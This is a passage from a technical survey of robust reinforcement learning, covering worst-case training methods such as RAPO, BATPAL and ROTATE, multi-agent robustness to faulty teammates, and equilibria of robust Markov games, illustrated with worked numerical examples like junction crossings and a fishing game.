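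3. Use a small network to predict λ, correct the prediction with a short search so that it respects the KL radius, and compute a worst-case target from the sampled values.
4. Update the policy and the critic with PPO, a standard training algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.
5. Give more weight to the simulators whose next states have low estimated values.

The fifth step multiplies each simulator's original weight by e^(−βh), where h is the average estimated value of that simulator's next states. A second KL limit determines β. With β = 0 the method uses the original weights, as domain randomisation does, and with a very large β it uses only the worst simulator. Applying the same formula to the three crossing values above with β = 0.1 gives a weighted average of 2.41, between the plain average of 4.80 and the minimum of −1.64.

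RAPO needs several simulators because each one is deterministic, and under a KL set nature cannot change an outcome that has probability one. Sampling from several simulators lets nature shift probability among their outcomes, but nature still cannot reach a next state that none of them produces.

Kim and Sreenath also show that taking the lowest of m equally likely values is severe, because it requires a KL radius of at least ln m. That is about 1.1 for the three simulators that Mankowitz and colleagues used, whereas a radius of 0.02 was enough to make crossing look worse than the detour.

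In a simulated walking task, policies were trained with mass, inertia, friction and motor torque between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values, then tested between 0.5 and 1.5 times. Inside the training range, RAPO performed close to ordinary PPO. Outside it, PPO's performance collapsed, while RAPO's declined only modestly. Removing either the λ network or the reweighting made the policy less robust, and removing both reduced robustness the most.

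In a harder simulated test, a drone had to move a load hanging from a cable along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The shifted test doubled both limits and the random disturbances. The table shows the typical distance between the load and the path in successful runs, and how often the drone crashed in the shifted test.

| Training method | Error, familiar conditions (cm) | Error, shifted conditions (cm) | Crashes, shifted conditions |
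|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Single learned adversary | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

RAPO lost almost no performance in familiar conditions, and domain randomisation beat the single learned adversary on every measure. The crash rates are less precise than they look. The paper bases them on 20 episodes, but 20 episodes cannot produce rates of 12 or 16 per cent, so the figures may combine several sets of runs. If RAPO's zero crashes do come from 20 episodes, its true crash rate could still plausibly be as high as about 14 per cent. RAPO also needs more computation per step than PPO.

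### Adding robustness after training

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) makes an agent more cautious when it acts, without changing its trained networks. The method is for agents that have learned a policy, a value function and a model of their environment. Before each move, the agent simulates many possible action sequences in its learned model. After every simulated step, the method shifts the predicted state a short distance in the direction that lowers its estimated value. The agent then chooses its action based on how well the sequences do under these pessimistic predictions.

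A learned model can be badly wrong in situations that are rare in its training data, and both the shifts and the new actions lead to such situations. The agent therefore uses several copies of the model, trained on different samples of the data, and stops a simulation early when their predictions differ too much. Without this safeguard, the method did worse than the original policy on a robot-arm task.

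The researchers tested it on that arm and on a simulated hopping robot, with five trained agents for each. They changed the arm's damping and gearing, and the hopper's mass and friction. In every case performance fell less than it did with the original policy. Planning without the pessimistic shifts already helped considerably on the arm task, so not all of the gain there came from pessimism. On the hopper, longer simulations and larger shifts improved performance up to a point, then reduced it.

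Designers can choose or change the size of the uncertainty set without retraining, which is the main advantage, but every move requires extra computing time. Each decision for the hopper took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds, depending on the graphics processor, which would be slow for a real hopping robot. Those timings are for simulations of 20 steps, while the main hopper setting used 40.

The method also lacks a guarantee. It uses the ordinary value function to identify bad states, because the agent never learned a worst-case one. With a one-step simulation, this amounts to a single application of the robust Bellman equation, but with longer simulations this equivalence no longer holds. Herremans and colleagues argue that both value functions will often give low values to the most dangerous states, since a fall ends the run under either. That is plausible for a hopping robot, but less so for tasks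 where a state is dangerous only in a model other than the nominal one.

### Robustness as regularisation

*Regularisation* means adding a penalty to an objective to discourage solutions that are too sensitive or too extreme. For several uncertainty sets, the worst-case value of a step is its ordinary value minus a penalty. In the table, "mean" is the expected worth of the next state under the nominal row.

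| What nature can change | Worst-case value | How exact |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state probabilities, total variation radius ρ | mean − ρ × (highest worth − lowest worth) | Exact for small ρ |
| Next-state probabilities, chi-squared radius ρ | mean − √ρ × standard deviation | Exact for small ρ |
| Next-state probabilities, KL radius ρ | mean − √(2ρ) × standard deviation | Approximate for small ρ |
| Each coordinate of the next state, by up to ε | value − ε × sum of the absolute slopes of the value function | Approximate for small ε |
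| The rewards in a state, with squared changes adding up to at most ε² | mean reward − ε × √(Σₐ π(a \| s)²) | Exact |

At the vehicle's second junction, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 14. With a chi-squared radius of 0.01, the formula gives 8 − 0.1 × 14 = 6.6, which is the exact worst case. With a KL radius of 0.02, it gives 5.2, but the exact worst case is 4.62.

The last row of the table holds because the worst case cuts each action's reward in proportion to how often the policy uses that action. A policy that always picks one action loses ε, while one that splits its choices equally between two actions loses about 0.71ε. Planning for uncertain rewards is therefore the same as ordinary planning with a penalty for predictable behaviour.

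These equivalences can greatly reduce the computation needed for robust training, because the algorithm only has to compute a penalty instead of searching for a worst kernel. They also help designers interpret penalties they already use. For example, a designer who subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation at each step is in effect guarding against the kernels in a chi-squared set, and can work out the set's radius. But the formulas apply to one step at a time, so the training algorithm has to recompute the penalty as the value function changes.

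The slope formula is least reliable for neural networks, whose slopes can change sharply over short distances. Chen and colleagues therefore take up to ten small steps to search for the worst nearby state, and also penalise steep slopes in the critic during training. On a simulated four-legged robot, this combination reached a higher final reward than ordinary PPO, the slope formula alone or the search alone. A real four-legged robot using the combination also performed better and moved more smoothly under disturbances than it did with the comparison methods.

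Flattening the critic also reduces its estimate of the damage that nature can do. This helps if the steep slopes come from errors in the network. But the true value function can also drop steeply, for example where a robot is about to lose its balance, and a critic that smooths over such a drop will underestimate the danger.

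## Treating other agents' unexpected behaviour as changed dynamics

When the other agents' policies are fixed, a Markov game becomes a single-agent decision process whose transition kernel includes their behaviour. An evaluator can therefore use single-agent methods to find out how much damage a change in that behaviour could do.

### The induced kernel

Let b stand for a combination of the other agents' actions, and let σ(b | s) be the probability that they choose it in state s. Averaging over b gives the *induced kernel* that the agent faces:

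P_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

This is the earlier formula for the kernel that agent i faces, with the others' policies combined into one joint policy σ. It assumes that the others react only to the current state. If they remember earlier moves, the state has to include whatever they remember.

Now suppose that the others switch from σ to σ′, and that the two joint policies differ by at most δ in total variation in every state. Then

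½ Σₛ′ | P_σ′(s′ | s, a) − P_σ(s′ | s, a) |

≤ ½ Σₛ′ Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) | σ′(b | s) − σ(b | s) |

= ½ Σ_b | σ′(b | s) − σ(b | s) | ≤ δ

The third line follows from the second because, for each b, the next-state probabilities sum to 1. The induced kernel therefore changes by at most δ.

If the other agents act independently and agent j's policy moves by δⱼ, the joint policy moves by at most the sum of the δⱼ. This follows from changing one agent's policy at a time, since each change moves the joint policy by exactly δⱼ while the other agents' probabilities stay the same. If ten vehicles each change their policies by 0.01, the induced kernel moves by at most 0.10. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

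The sum is not a valid bound if the agents start to coordinate. Suppose two vehicles each turn left half the time, independently, and then new software makes them always turn the same way. Each vehicle still turns left half the time, so neither policy seems to have changed, but the joint policy has changed by 0.5.

Rewards can change as well. In the prisoner's dilemma that Villin and colleagues use, a player who cooperates earns 4 if the other player also cooperates and 0 if the other defects. The game has only one state, so the kernel never changes, and an uncertainty set for the kernel alone would miss this change in reward. Designers can avoid this by recording the others' latest actions as part of the next state, so that the reward r(s, a, s′) changes along with the kernel.

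These changes add up over a run. If the rewards for one move differ by at most R, an unexpected action with k moves left can change the expected return by at most kR. Over T moves, the expected return therefore changes by at most δR × T(T + 1)/2.

### Dynamics that no opponent could produce

Every opponent whose policy has moved by at most δ induces a kernel within δ of the nominal one, but most kernels within δ do not correspond to any opponent, because other agents can only produce mixtures of the rows P(· | s, a, b) that the game already contains. For example, the other firm's vehicle can cause a collision at a junction, but it cannot put the delivery vehicle at the bottom of the lift shaft, even though a total variation ball allows this.

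The ball can also be too large when the other agents have only a weak influence. If failing to give way causes a collision only half the time, a change of 0.02 in the other vehicle's policy changes the kernel by only 0.01.

When designers know how the others' actions affect the next state, they can avoid both problems by placing the uncertainty set around σ and deriving the induced kernels from it. Otherwise, the ball around the induced kernel still gives a valid lower bound, though possibly a very pessimistic one.

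### Unexpected behaviour at the junctions

Suppose the other firm's vehicle behaves as usual with probability 1 − ε at each junction, and with probability ε does whatever harms the delivery vehicle most, which is to refuse to give way. With ε = 0.02, a crossing succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Then

v(junction 2) = 100 × 0.9604 − 90 = 6.04

v(junction 1) = 100 × 0.9604² − 90 = 2.24

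This is the same value as under a contamination set with θ = 0.02, but the detour is now clearly the better choice. The other vehicle never appears on the detour, so the detour keeps its value of 4. When the contamination set covered every row, it lowered that value to 2.12, which made crossing look slightly better.

Crossing is worth more than 4 only when 0.98 × (1 − ε) is above 0.9695. The detour is therefore better once ε exceeds about 0.011, or roughly one unexpected refusal in 94 encounters.

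### What the opponent knows and when it chooses

As at the fork, the shape of the uncertainty set depends on what the opponent sees before it acts. If the opponent moves at the same time as the agent, the set is s-rectangular, because a single distribution over the opponent's actions determines the rows for all of the agent's actions. If the opponent sees the agent's action first, the set is (s,a)-rectangular.

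Grand-Clément shows how to write both cases as two-player games. When the adversary moves second, the game has an extra state for each state-action pair, where the adversary chooses the transition probabilities. Each original step takes two moves, so the discount factor for one move is √γ. When both players move at once, the game keeps the original states. Designers who don't know whether another driver can react in time can use the (s,a)-rectangular set as the safe assumption, because it allows everything a simultaneous opponent could do.

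An opponent with a fixed hidden *type* fits neither shape. Suppose that 1 driver in 50 never gives way, the rest give way 98 per cent of the time, and the vehicle meets the same driver at both junctions. It completes the run with probability 0.98 × 0.98² ≈ 0.941, so crossing is worth 4.12, well above 2.24, although the chance of meeting a hostile driver at the first junction is again 0.02. The value is higher because getting through the first junction shows that the driver is not hostile. A rectangular set would still allow a hostile driver at the second junction.

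As with a short list of simulators, evaluating a fixed policy against a few types of other agents is easy, but finding the best policy is much harder. The agent may gain by testing which type it faces, and Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy is intractable in general, even with only two possible transition kernels whose probabilities are known.

### Planning for occasional loss of control

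Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, build the chance of an attack into the learning rule. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. They assume that in each state an attacker takes control of the agent with probability κ and picks its worst action. The learning target becomes

r + γ [ (1 − κ) maxₐ Q(s′, a) + κ minₐ Q(s′, a) ]

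The agent can learn from this target without experiencing an attack, as long as the designer supplies κ. A contraction argument like the one for the robust Bellman equation shows that the estimates converge for a fixed κ.

For a team of two where the attacker can control one agent at a time, the value of the next state is

(1 − κ) max max Q + (κ/2) min over a₁ max over a₂ Q + (κ/2) min over a₂ max over a₁ Q

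Klima and colleagues describe the attacker as moving last, but in their formula the healthy agent moves last, choosing the best reply to the corrupted action. The order can greatly change the result. If two robots earn 10 for picking the same lane and 0 otherwise, the formula gives 10 even under attack, but an attacker that moved last could hold them to 0.

They tested the two-agent version on a grid with puddles, where one agent moved a shared robot vertically and the other horizontally. The penalty was 1 for each move and 100 for each puddle. Ordinary Q-learning found a path of six moves. With κ = 0.01 the robot still took six moves but kept further from the puddles, and with κ = 0.1 it took a safer path of eight moves.

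After training without attacks, the agents faced attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2, with κ set to the true probability. The robust version of Q-learning did best across the whole range. It also usually beat the ordinary methods when κ was fixed at 0.1 and the true probability was different. In a single-agent task beside a cliff, the advantage was small, partly because there were few alternative paths.

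### Treating every other agent as an adversary

Large problems need neural networks, and the other agents' actions may be continuous, such as a steering angle. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduces M3DDPG for this case. Each agent has a critic that takes all agents' actions as input. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value when the others' actions shift in the most harmful way within a limited range.

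Finding the most harmful shift in the other agents' actions exactly is intractable, so M3DDPG takes one small step from their current actions in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate fastest. Agents trained with M3DDPG did significantly better than those trained with existing methods in four environments that mixed cooperation and competition.

*ROMAX* (2021) points out that the single step may find only a locally bad action. For example, steering slightly left might cause a small delay, while steering hard right causes a crash. If the estimate initially falls faster to the left, the method prepares the agent for the delay and misses the crash. The value it finds is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case value.

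M3DDPG can also be too cautious, because it assumes that all the other agents become harmful at once. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) reports that this pessimism hurts performance in partly or fully cooperative tasks. But preparing separately for each possible group of faulty agents soon becomes impractical, since a team of ten has 1,023 such groups.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) trains agents without adversaries. It adds a penalty that grows with the *mutual information* between the agents' past observations and their actions, which measures how strongly the actions depend on that history. Agents that depend less on their teammates' behaviour are harder to mislead. In a test with real robots, the method did 14.29 per cent better than the best alternative. The penalty needs careful tuning, because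 a strong one could also discourage agents from using their history to work out which teammate has failed.

### Learning which teammate has failed

In a *Byzantine* failure, a component may behave arbitrarily and the others don't know which component it is. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent a hidden type that stays fixed for an episode. Type 0 means the agent cooperates, and type 1 means an adversary replaces its actions. From the team's point of view, this replacement is part of the transition kernel.

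Earlier methods choose policies that do well on average over the possible types. EIR-MAPPO instead lets each agent update its beliefs as it watches the others, so it can cooperate with those that seem reliable and protect itself from the one that does not. A neural network estimates these beliefs, since calculating them exactly would require knowing the other agents' policies.

Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes on, this approach does at least as well against a worst-case adversary as using the initial probabilities throughout. The proof relies on the beliefs converging to the true types. In a short task, an adversary that behaves normally until the decisive moment gives its teammates little to learn from.

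Averaged over several kinds of attack and malfunction, the method earned 5.81 per cent more reward than the other methods in a small matrix game, 5.88 per cent more in a task where four agents collect food, and 25.45 per cent more in a StarCraft II battle.

EIR-MAPPO still assumes that a compromised agent does as much harm as possible. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, argue that many real failures are less severe and call for a different response. Their method, BATPAL, starts with a reference team trained without attacks. It defines the *severity* of an adversarial policy ρ as

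η = ( V_max − V_ρ ) / ( V_max − V_min )

V_max is the reference team's normal value, V_ρ is its value when one member follows ρ, and V_min is the lowest value that any policy for that member can cause. BATPAL divides this scale into K equal levels. For each level, it searches for the adversary that most damages the team in training while keeping its effect on the reference team within that level.

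The adversary's search therefore involves two induced kernels. The one induced by the team in training determines how much damage the adversary does, and the one induced by the reference team determines the adversary's level. The team in training faces adversaries from all the levels and learns to estimate which one it is facing.

Dividing the adversaries into levels limits the team's regret, the gap between its value and that of the best response to the adversary it meets. If the team plays the best worst-case policy for level k, its regret against any adversary in that level is at most

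(k/K) × ( V_max − V_min )

The regret against level k is bounded because no response can earn more than V_max, the reference team never falls below V_max by more than the bound, and the robust policy's worst case is at least as good as the reference team's. If V_max is 100 and V_min is 20, a single level gives a regret bound of 80 for every adversary, while four levels reduce it to 20 for the mildest. The bound applies when the team knows which member has failed and how severely, but in practice it has to estimate both.

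Kazari and Dán compared the methods in four environments. The table shows win rates in a StarCraft II battle where one member of a five-agent team may be compromised. The middle column averages three attacks that did not appear in any method's training. The last column averages all ten attacks, four of which came from BATPAL's training.

| Training method | No attack | Three unseen attacks | All ten attacks |
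|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (MAPPO) | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Population of adversaries | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Adjustable adversary | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| BATPAL | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Separate team trained for each attack | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

BATPAL clearly leads on the unseen attacks, which are the fairer comparison. Kazari and Dán describe its performance as nearly free of regret in many cases, but in the food-collecting task it scored 0.35 against the most severe level of attack, compared with 0.62 for a team trained for that attack. All the attacks are learned policies, so a better-trained attacker might do more damage.

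Removing the team's beliefs cut its win rate from 0.72 to 0.33 against one of the unseen attacks in the StarCraft battle. Giving the team the adversary's true severity instead of an estimate was no better, at 0.34, because, as Kazari and Dán explain, severity does not identify the attack itself.

### When the worst partner makes every policy fail

These methods assume that a known team has lost one of its members. In *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met, as when a surgical robot works with a new surgeon. The obvious approach of training the agent to do as well as possible with the worst partner in a large collection fails if the collection includes a saboteur.

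Suppose a robot and a partner must lift a crate together, one at each end. One kind of partner always takes the left end and works fast, so a successful lift earns 10. Another always takes the right end and works slowly, so a successful lift earns 6. A third kind, a saboteur, never lifts. The robot must choose an end before it sees the partner, and takes the right end with probability x.

| Partner | Expected reward | Best possible reward | Regret |
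|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the left end | 10x | 10 | 10(1 − x) |
| Takes the right end | 6(1 − x) | 6 | 6x |
| Never lifts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case reward is 0 for every x, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer one policy over another. Likewise, if nature always picks the saboteur during training, the robot never learns to lift a crate with anyone else.

*Minimax regret* selects the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The saboteur now has no effect on the choice, because the robot's regret with it is always 0. The other two regrets are equal at x = 0.625, where the robot's regret is at most 3.75.

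Removing the saboteur and maximising the worst-case reward gives a different answer, x = 0.375, with an expected reward of 3.75 with either partner. This criterion gives priority to the partner with whom the robot can earn least, rather than the one with whom it has most to lose, as minimax regret does. Villin and colleagues recommend worst-case reward when results must not fall below some level, as in surgery.

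Regret takes a lot of computation to calculate because finding the best possible reward with each partner means training a separate policy for each. To reduce this computation, Villin and colleagues instead maximise worst-case reward but exclude partners with whom all policies score the same. This condition removes only complete saboteurs. A partner with whom the best policy earns 0.1 and all others earn 0 would remain and would still determine the worst case.

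Their training method assigns a probability to each combination of partners. It repeatedly shifts probability towards the combinations where the agent has the lowest reward or the highest regret, then improves the agent's policy on the new mixture. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma with nine training partners, maximising worst-case reward produced a policy that mostly defected. It guaranteed 3 points, 1 per round, even against a partner who always defects. Its largest regret was 9, the loss to each of two copies if both always defect and earn 3 instead of 12. Training for minimax regret cut the largest regret to 3.79 but lowered the worst score to 2.26.

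Villin and colleagues also prove that a policy's worst-case guarantee weakens only gradually if new partners resemble the training partners, but the resulting guarantee can be too weak to use. They created 512 test partners whose policies differed from a training policy by up to 0.25 in total variation. With rewards between 0 and 5 and three rounds, the earlier bound allows a loss of 0.25 × 5 × 6 = 7.5 points, more than the 3 points originally guaranteed for the defecting policy. The defecting policy's worst score in the test was still 3, because always defecting earns at least 1 point per round whatever the partner does.

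A second experiment used a cooking game where two players deliver soup together. The table shows the agents' scores with partners they had not trained with.

| Training objective | Average score | Score with worst partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reward | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Worst-case regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Average over an equal mix of partners | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
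| Reward when playing with copies of itself | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

Both robust objectives clearly beat the equal mix, but with only three training runs each, their worst scores and largest regrets are too close to rank the two. Surprisingly, training for worst-case reward also gave a higher *average* with the training partners than training for that average did. Villin and colleagues suggest that concentrating on difficult partners may speed up learning. If so, part of the gain comes from better training, not from caution. The worst score fell from 225.3 with the training partners to 66.0 with new ones, although the same procedure produced both groups.

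### Limiting the search to competent partners

A fixed set of partners can omit behaviour that the agent will meet later. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) instead alternates between training new partners to maximise the agent's regret and training the agent with all the partners found so far.

Using regret alone, this search can still select saboteurs. A partner can work perfectly with one teammate but refuse to cooperate with anyone who behaves differently. The agent's regret is large because it earns little reward with a partner that makes high reward possible, but that leaves it with almost no reward to learn from.

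Wang and colleagues call a partner *competent* if it can earn at least K with its best teammate. To encourage competence, they add λ times that best reward to the regret that the partner maximises. They prove that the resulting partner's best reward is at least

( λ R_max + R_min ) / ( λ + 1 )

where R_max is the highest reward that any team can earn and R_min is the lowest that any partner can cause the agent to earn. If these are 10 and 0, then λ = 1 guarantees a best reward of at least 5, and λ = 4 guarantees at least 8.

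A partner can be competent from the start of a task but incompetent in situations that arise later. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the session if anyone comes too close. Its best teammate keeps clear of it and never triggers the stop, but once the robot has stopped, nobody can finish a dish. ROTATE therefore also measures regret and competence from situations that arise during play. Its guarantee covers the average over these situations, so a partner could still be incompetent in a few of them.

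They tested this in a five-step game where either player could end the run with a sabotage action that cost the team 1 point. Partners trained to maximise regret from the start of the game chose sabotage almost every time in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

ROTATE had the highest average score in five of six larger tasks, where the trained agents played with 9 to 13 new partners per task. In the sixth, a kitchen where each cook can work alone, the highest score went to an agent trained with partners that minimised its reward. That training method did worst among those compared with ROTATE in two tasks where the players have to cooperate to earn anything. This supports the argument that such partners harm training mainly when the agent depends on its partner.

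How strongly to insist on competence depends on the task. In one kitchen, moderate values of λ gave the best results with new partners, while in a food-collecting task higher values kept improving the results. Wang and colleagues tested agents only with competent partners, so the results measure how well an agent adapts to unfamiliar but willing partners, not how it would cope with one that breaks down or turns hostile.

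## Equilibria when every agent plans for its own worst case

The methods above protect one agent or one team, while the other agents follow fixed policies or act as nature. But often every agent has reason to be cautious. For example, when two firms' vehicles share a junction, both firms work from imperfect models, and the best policy for each depends on how cautious the other is. A *robust equilibrium* is a joint policy in which no agent can improve its own worst-case return by changing only its own policy.

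### The robust Markov game

In a *robust Markov game*, each agent i has its own uncertainty set 𝒫ᵢ. The sets usually surround the same nominal kernel, but their radii can differ. Agent i judges a joint policy π by its own worst-case value:

Vᵢ(π) = min over P in 𝒫ᵢ of agent i's value under π and P

Shi and colleagues describe this as a game with 2n players: n agents and a separate adversary for each. The definitions of Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium carry over, with Vᵢ in place of the ordinary value. In a **robust Nash equilibrium**, for example, no agent can raise its own Vᵢ by changing its policy alone. A joint policy is an ε-robust equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε by deviating.

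In the game of Chicken described earlier, two drivers meet at a junction. If both give way, each gets 6, and if only one does, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose now that when both stay on course, they crash with probability 0.75 and each get 0, and otherwise narrowly miss each other and each get 4. Staying on course together is then worth 1 to each driver in the nominal model. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each driver stays on course with probability 0.5 and gets 4 on average.

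If the crash probability could be wrong by up to 0.25 and everything else is known, both drivers plan for a certain crash, so they value staying on course together at 0. In the symmetric robust equilibrium, each stays on course only a third of the time, and the worst-case value is about 4.67, compared with 3.75 for the nominal equilibrium. In this game, caution helps both drivers even if the nominal model is right, because they crash less often and get about 4.78 each. In some other games, mutual caution leaves everyone worse off.

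The device described earlier, which works like a traffic light, does better still. Each driver gets 5 on average, whatever the crash probability, because the two never stay on course together. A driver told to give way expects 4 from obeying. Disobeying is also worth 4 in the nominal model but only 3.5 in the worst case, so the uncertainty gives that driver a stronger reason to obey.

### From operations research to reinforcement learning

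Wang traces the model to Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011), who introduced robust stochastic games with discounted rewards and proved that equilibria exist. Their work extended an idea that Aghassi and Bertsimas had developed for one-shot games with uncertain payoffs.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied the game model to reinforcement learning. Its motivation was autonomous car racing, where policies trained in a simulator often did poorly in practice. The paper also distinguished errors in the environment model from changes in the opponents' policies, the problem M3DDPG addresses.

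Zhang and colleagues' existence result covers uncertain rewards and transitions, but their algorithms handle only uncertain rewards. One is a form of Q-learning that keeps a table of estimated values for every agent. After each move, it uses the current estimates to compute an equilibrium between the agents and nature, then uses the result as the next learning target. They could prove convergence only under restrictive conditions, and finding an equilibrium at every update takes a lot of computation.

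A second algorithm uses neural networks. Each agent has a policy network, and nature has a separate network against each agent, which picks that agent's rewards from the uncertainty set. Training updates each agent's network to raise that agent's return and nature's opposing network to lower it. In several standard cooperative and competitive test environments, this algorithm outperformed methods that ignored the uncertainty. It treats the transition kernel as known, so the result is evidence of robustness to wrong rewards more than to wrong dynamics.

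### The fishing example

The earlier game between a fisherman and an enforcement officer is sensitive to a single parameter. It also shows what a robust equilibrium can and cannot fix. In each round, the fisherman fishes legally or illegally, and the officer chooses whether to patrol. Illegal fishing leads to a punishment with probability p. The state is the number of punishments so far, and the fisherman loses the licence at the hundredth. The table gives the expected rewards for one round, with the fisherman's first.

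| | Officer stays in | Officer patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Fish legally | −1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Fish illegally | −20p, 1 | −20p, 3 − 2p |

The fisherman loses 1 per round by fishing legally and 20 per punishment, so illegal fishing is better exactly when p is below 0.05. In city A, where p = 0.049, the expected loss from illegal fishing is 0.98 per round. The fisherman always fishes illegally, the officer always patrols, and the fisherman's licence is lost after about 2,040 rounds on average. In city B, where p = 0.051, the expected loss is 1.02, so the fisherman fishes legally and the officer does not patrol.

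In the robust version, both players allow for an error of 0.005 in p. The fisherman in city A plans for p = 0.054, which makes the expected cost of illegal fishing 1.08. In city B the worst case is 0.056, and the cost is 1.12. The robust equilibrium in both cities is now legal fishing with no patrols.

However, planning for the worst case only moves the point at which behaviour changes. With a radius of 0.005, the fisherman switches at a nominal p of 0.045 instead of 0.05. Two cities with nominal values of 0.044 and 0.046 would again have opposite equilibria.

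The fisherman becomes cautious because the expected penalty for illegal fishing is uncertain, not to avoid losing the licence. In the paper's appendix, the rewards at the hundredth punishment have the same expected values as in every other state, so losing the licence does not lower the fisherman's expected reward. Every state therefore has the same value, and how fast the count rises makes no difference to either player. The parameter p matters only because it also sets the expected penalty for a round of illegal fishing. Shi and colleagues accordingly attribute the robust solution to uncertainty about the reward, not about the transitions. If the expected penalty stayed at 0.98 and only the speed of the count were uncertain, the fisherman in city A would go on fishing illegally.

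According to the paper, the example illustrates environmental uncertainty in general and falls outside the class of games its theorems cover, in which the rewards are known. It does not show protection against wrong dynamics.

### What a robust equilibrium guarantees

If the true kernel lies in every agent's uncertainty set and all agents follow the equilibrium, each agent's expected return is at least its worst-case value. This guarantee has two important limits.

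When each agent plans for its own worst case, the agents may be preparing for different dynamics. Suppose two vehicles race for one loading bay. The winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10, and each wins with probability 0.5 in the nominal model. With a total variation radius of 0.1, each vehicle plans for a 0.4 chance of winning, which gives it a worst-case value of −2. The two worst-case values add up to −4, although the true payoffs always add up to 0. A regulator who wants to know the worst total outcome needs to minimize the sum of the returns over a single uncertainty set.

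The guarantee covers changed dynamics only while the other agents keep to their equilibrium policies. In the junction game, a driver who follows the symmetric robust equilibrium has a worst-case value of 4.67. If the other driver instead always stays on course, this falls to about 1.33, even though the junction itself has not changed. To protect an agent against such behaviour as well, its uncertainty set has to include that behaviour, for instance as a change in the kernel.

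This can happen even when the other driver is not hostile. The junction game also has two equilibria in which one driver always gives way and the other always stays on course. If each driver's designers compute the equilibrium that favours their own vehicle, both vehicles stay on course. Their policies come from different equilibria and do not form an equilibrium together, and the worst-case value is 0.

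### When an equilibrium exists

In a game with a fixed number of moves and rectangular uncertainty sets, working backwards from the last move produces a robust equilibrium. At the last move, each state is a one-shot game, and every finite one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium. At each earlier move, each state is again a one-shot game, in which an agent's payoff for a joint action is its reward plus its robust backup. The equilibria of these one-shot games together form a robust equilibrium of the whole game.

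A game that goes on forever has no last move, so proofs that an equilibrium exists can't work backward from the end and usually rely on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Each joint policy has a set of best responses, made up of the policies that would be best for each agent if the others kept theirs. If these sets are never empty, contain every mixture of their members, and change without sudden jumps as the joint policy changes, then some joint policy is a best response to itself, which makes it an equilibrium. For discounted rewards, Zhang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists when the states and actions are finite and the uncertainty sets are compact, meaning closed and bounded.

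Long-run average rewards are harder, because a small change in policy can determine where the game ends up forever. The *Big Match*, which Gillette introduced in 1957, has this problem even without any uncertainty. Every day one player picks 0 or 1, and the other tries to predict the choice and earns 1 for a correct guess. The game continues as long as the prediction is 0, but the first time the predictor says 1, that day's reward repeats forever.

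Suppose the predictor follows a stationary policy, with the same probabilities every day. If it ever says 1 with positive probability, the opponent can always pick 0, and the predictor will sooner or later lock in a wrong guess. The predictor would then do better by always saying 0. But if it always says 0, the opponent can always pick 1, and the predictor should switch to saying 1. So no pair of stationary policies is stable. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) uses the Big Match as the standard example of a game where long-run guarantees require memory. The paper covers uncertainty about how much the players value the future, and lists imprecise transition probabilities as an open problem.

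*Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) gives two conditions under which a stationary robust Nash equilibrium exists. Both require compact and convex uncertainty sets.

- The game is *irreducible*: under every joint policy and every kernel in the set, play can get from any state to any other.
- The game is *weakly communicating*: apart from states that play eventually leaves for good, each agent can get from any state to any other by choosing a suitable policy, whatever the others do. The robust Bellman equation for the agent's best policy must also have only one solution, up to adding a constant.

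The proof of the irreducible case requires the robust Bellman equation for a single agent with average rewards to have a solution. An earlier published proof that it does was wrong, so the paper first gives a new proof. It also shows that the equilibria of discounted games approximate those of irreducible average-reward games when the discount factor is close enough to 1.

Roch and Wang also construct a game that is meant to have no stationary robust equilibrium. Two players each choose action 1 or 2 once. If their choices differ, the game moves to a bad state, where player 1 earns 0 forever. If both choose 1, the game moves to a good state, where player 1 earns 1 per step, with probability 1 under one kernel and one half under another (the paper also allows other values than one half). If both choose 2, the kernels swap these probabilities. Player 2's rewards are the negative of player 1's.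 According to their calculation, player 1 can guarantee a worst-case value of only 1/4, but player 2 cannot hold that value below 1/3, so no pair of policies is stable.

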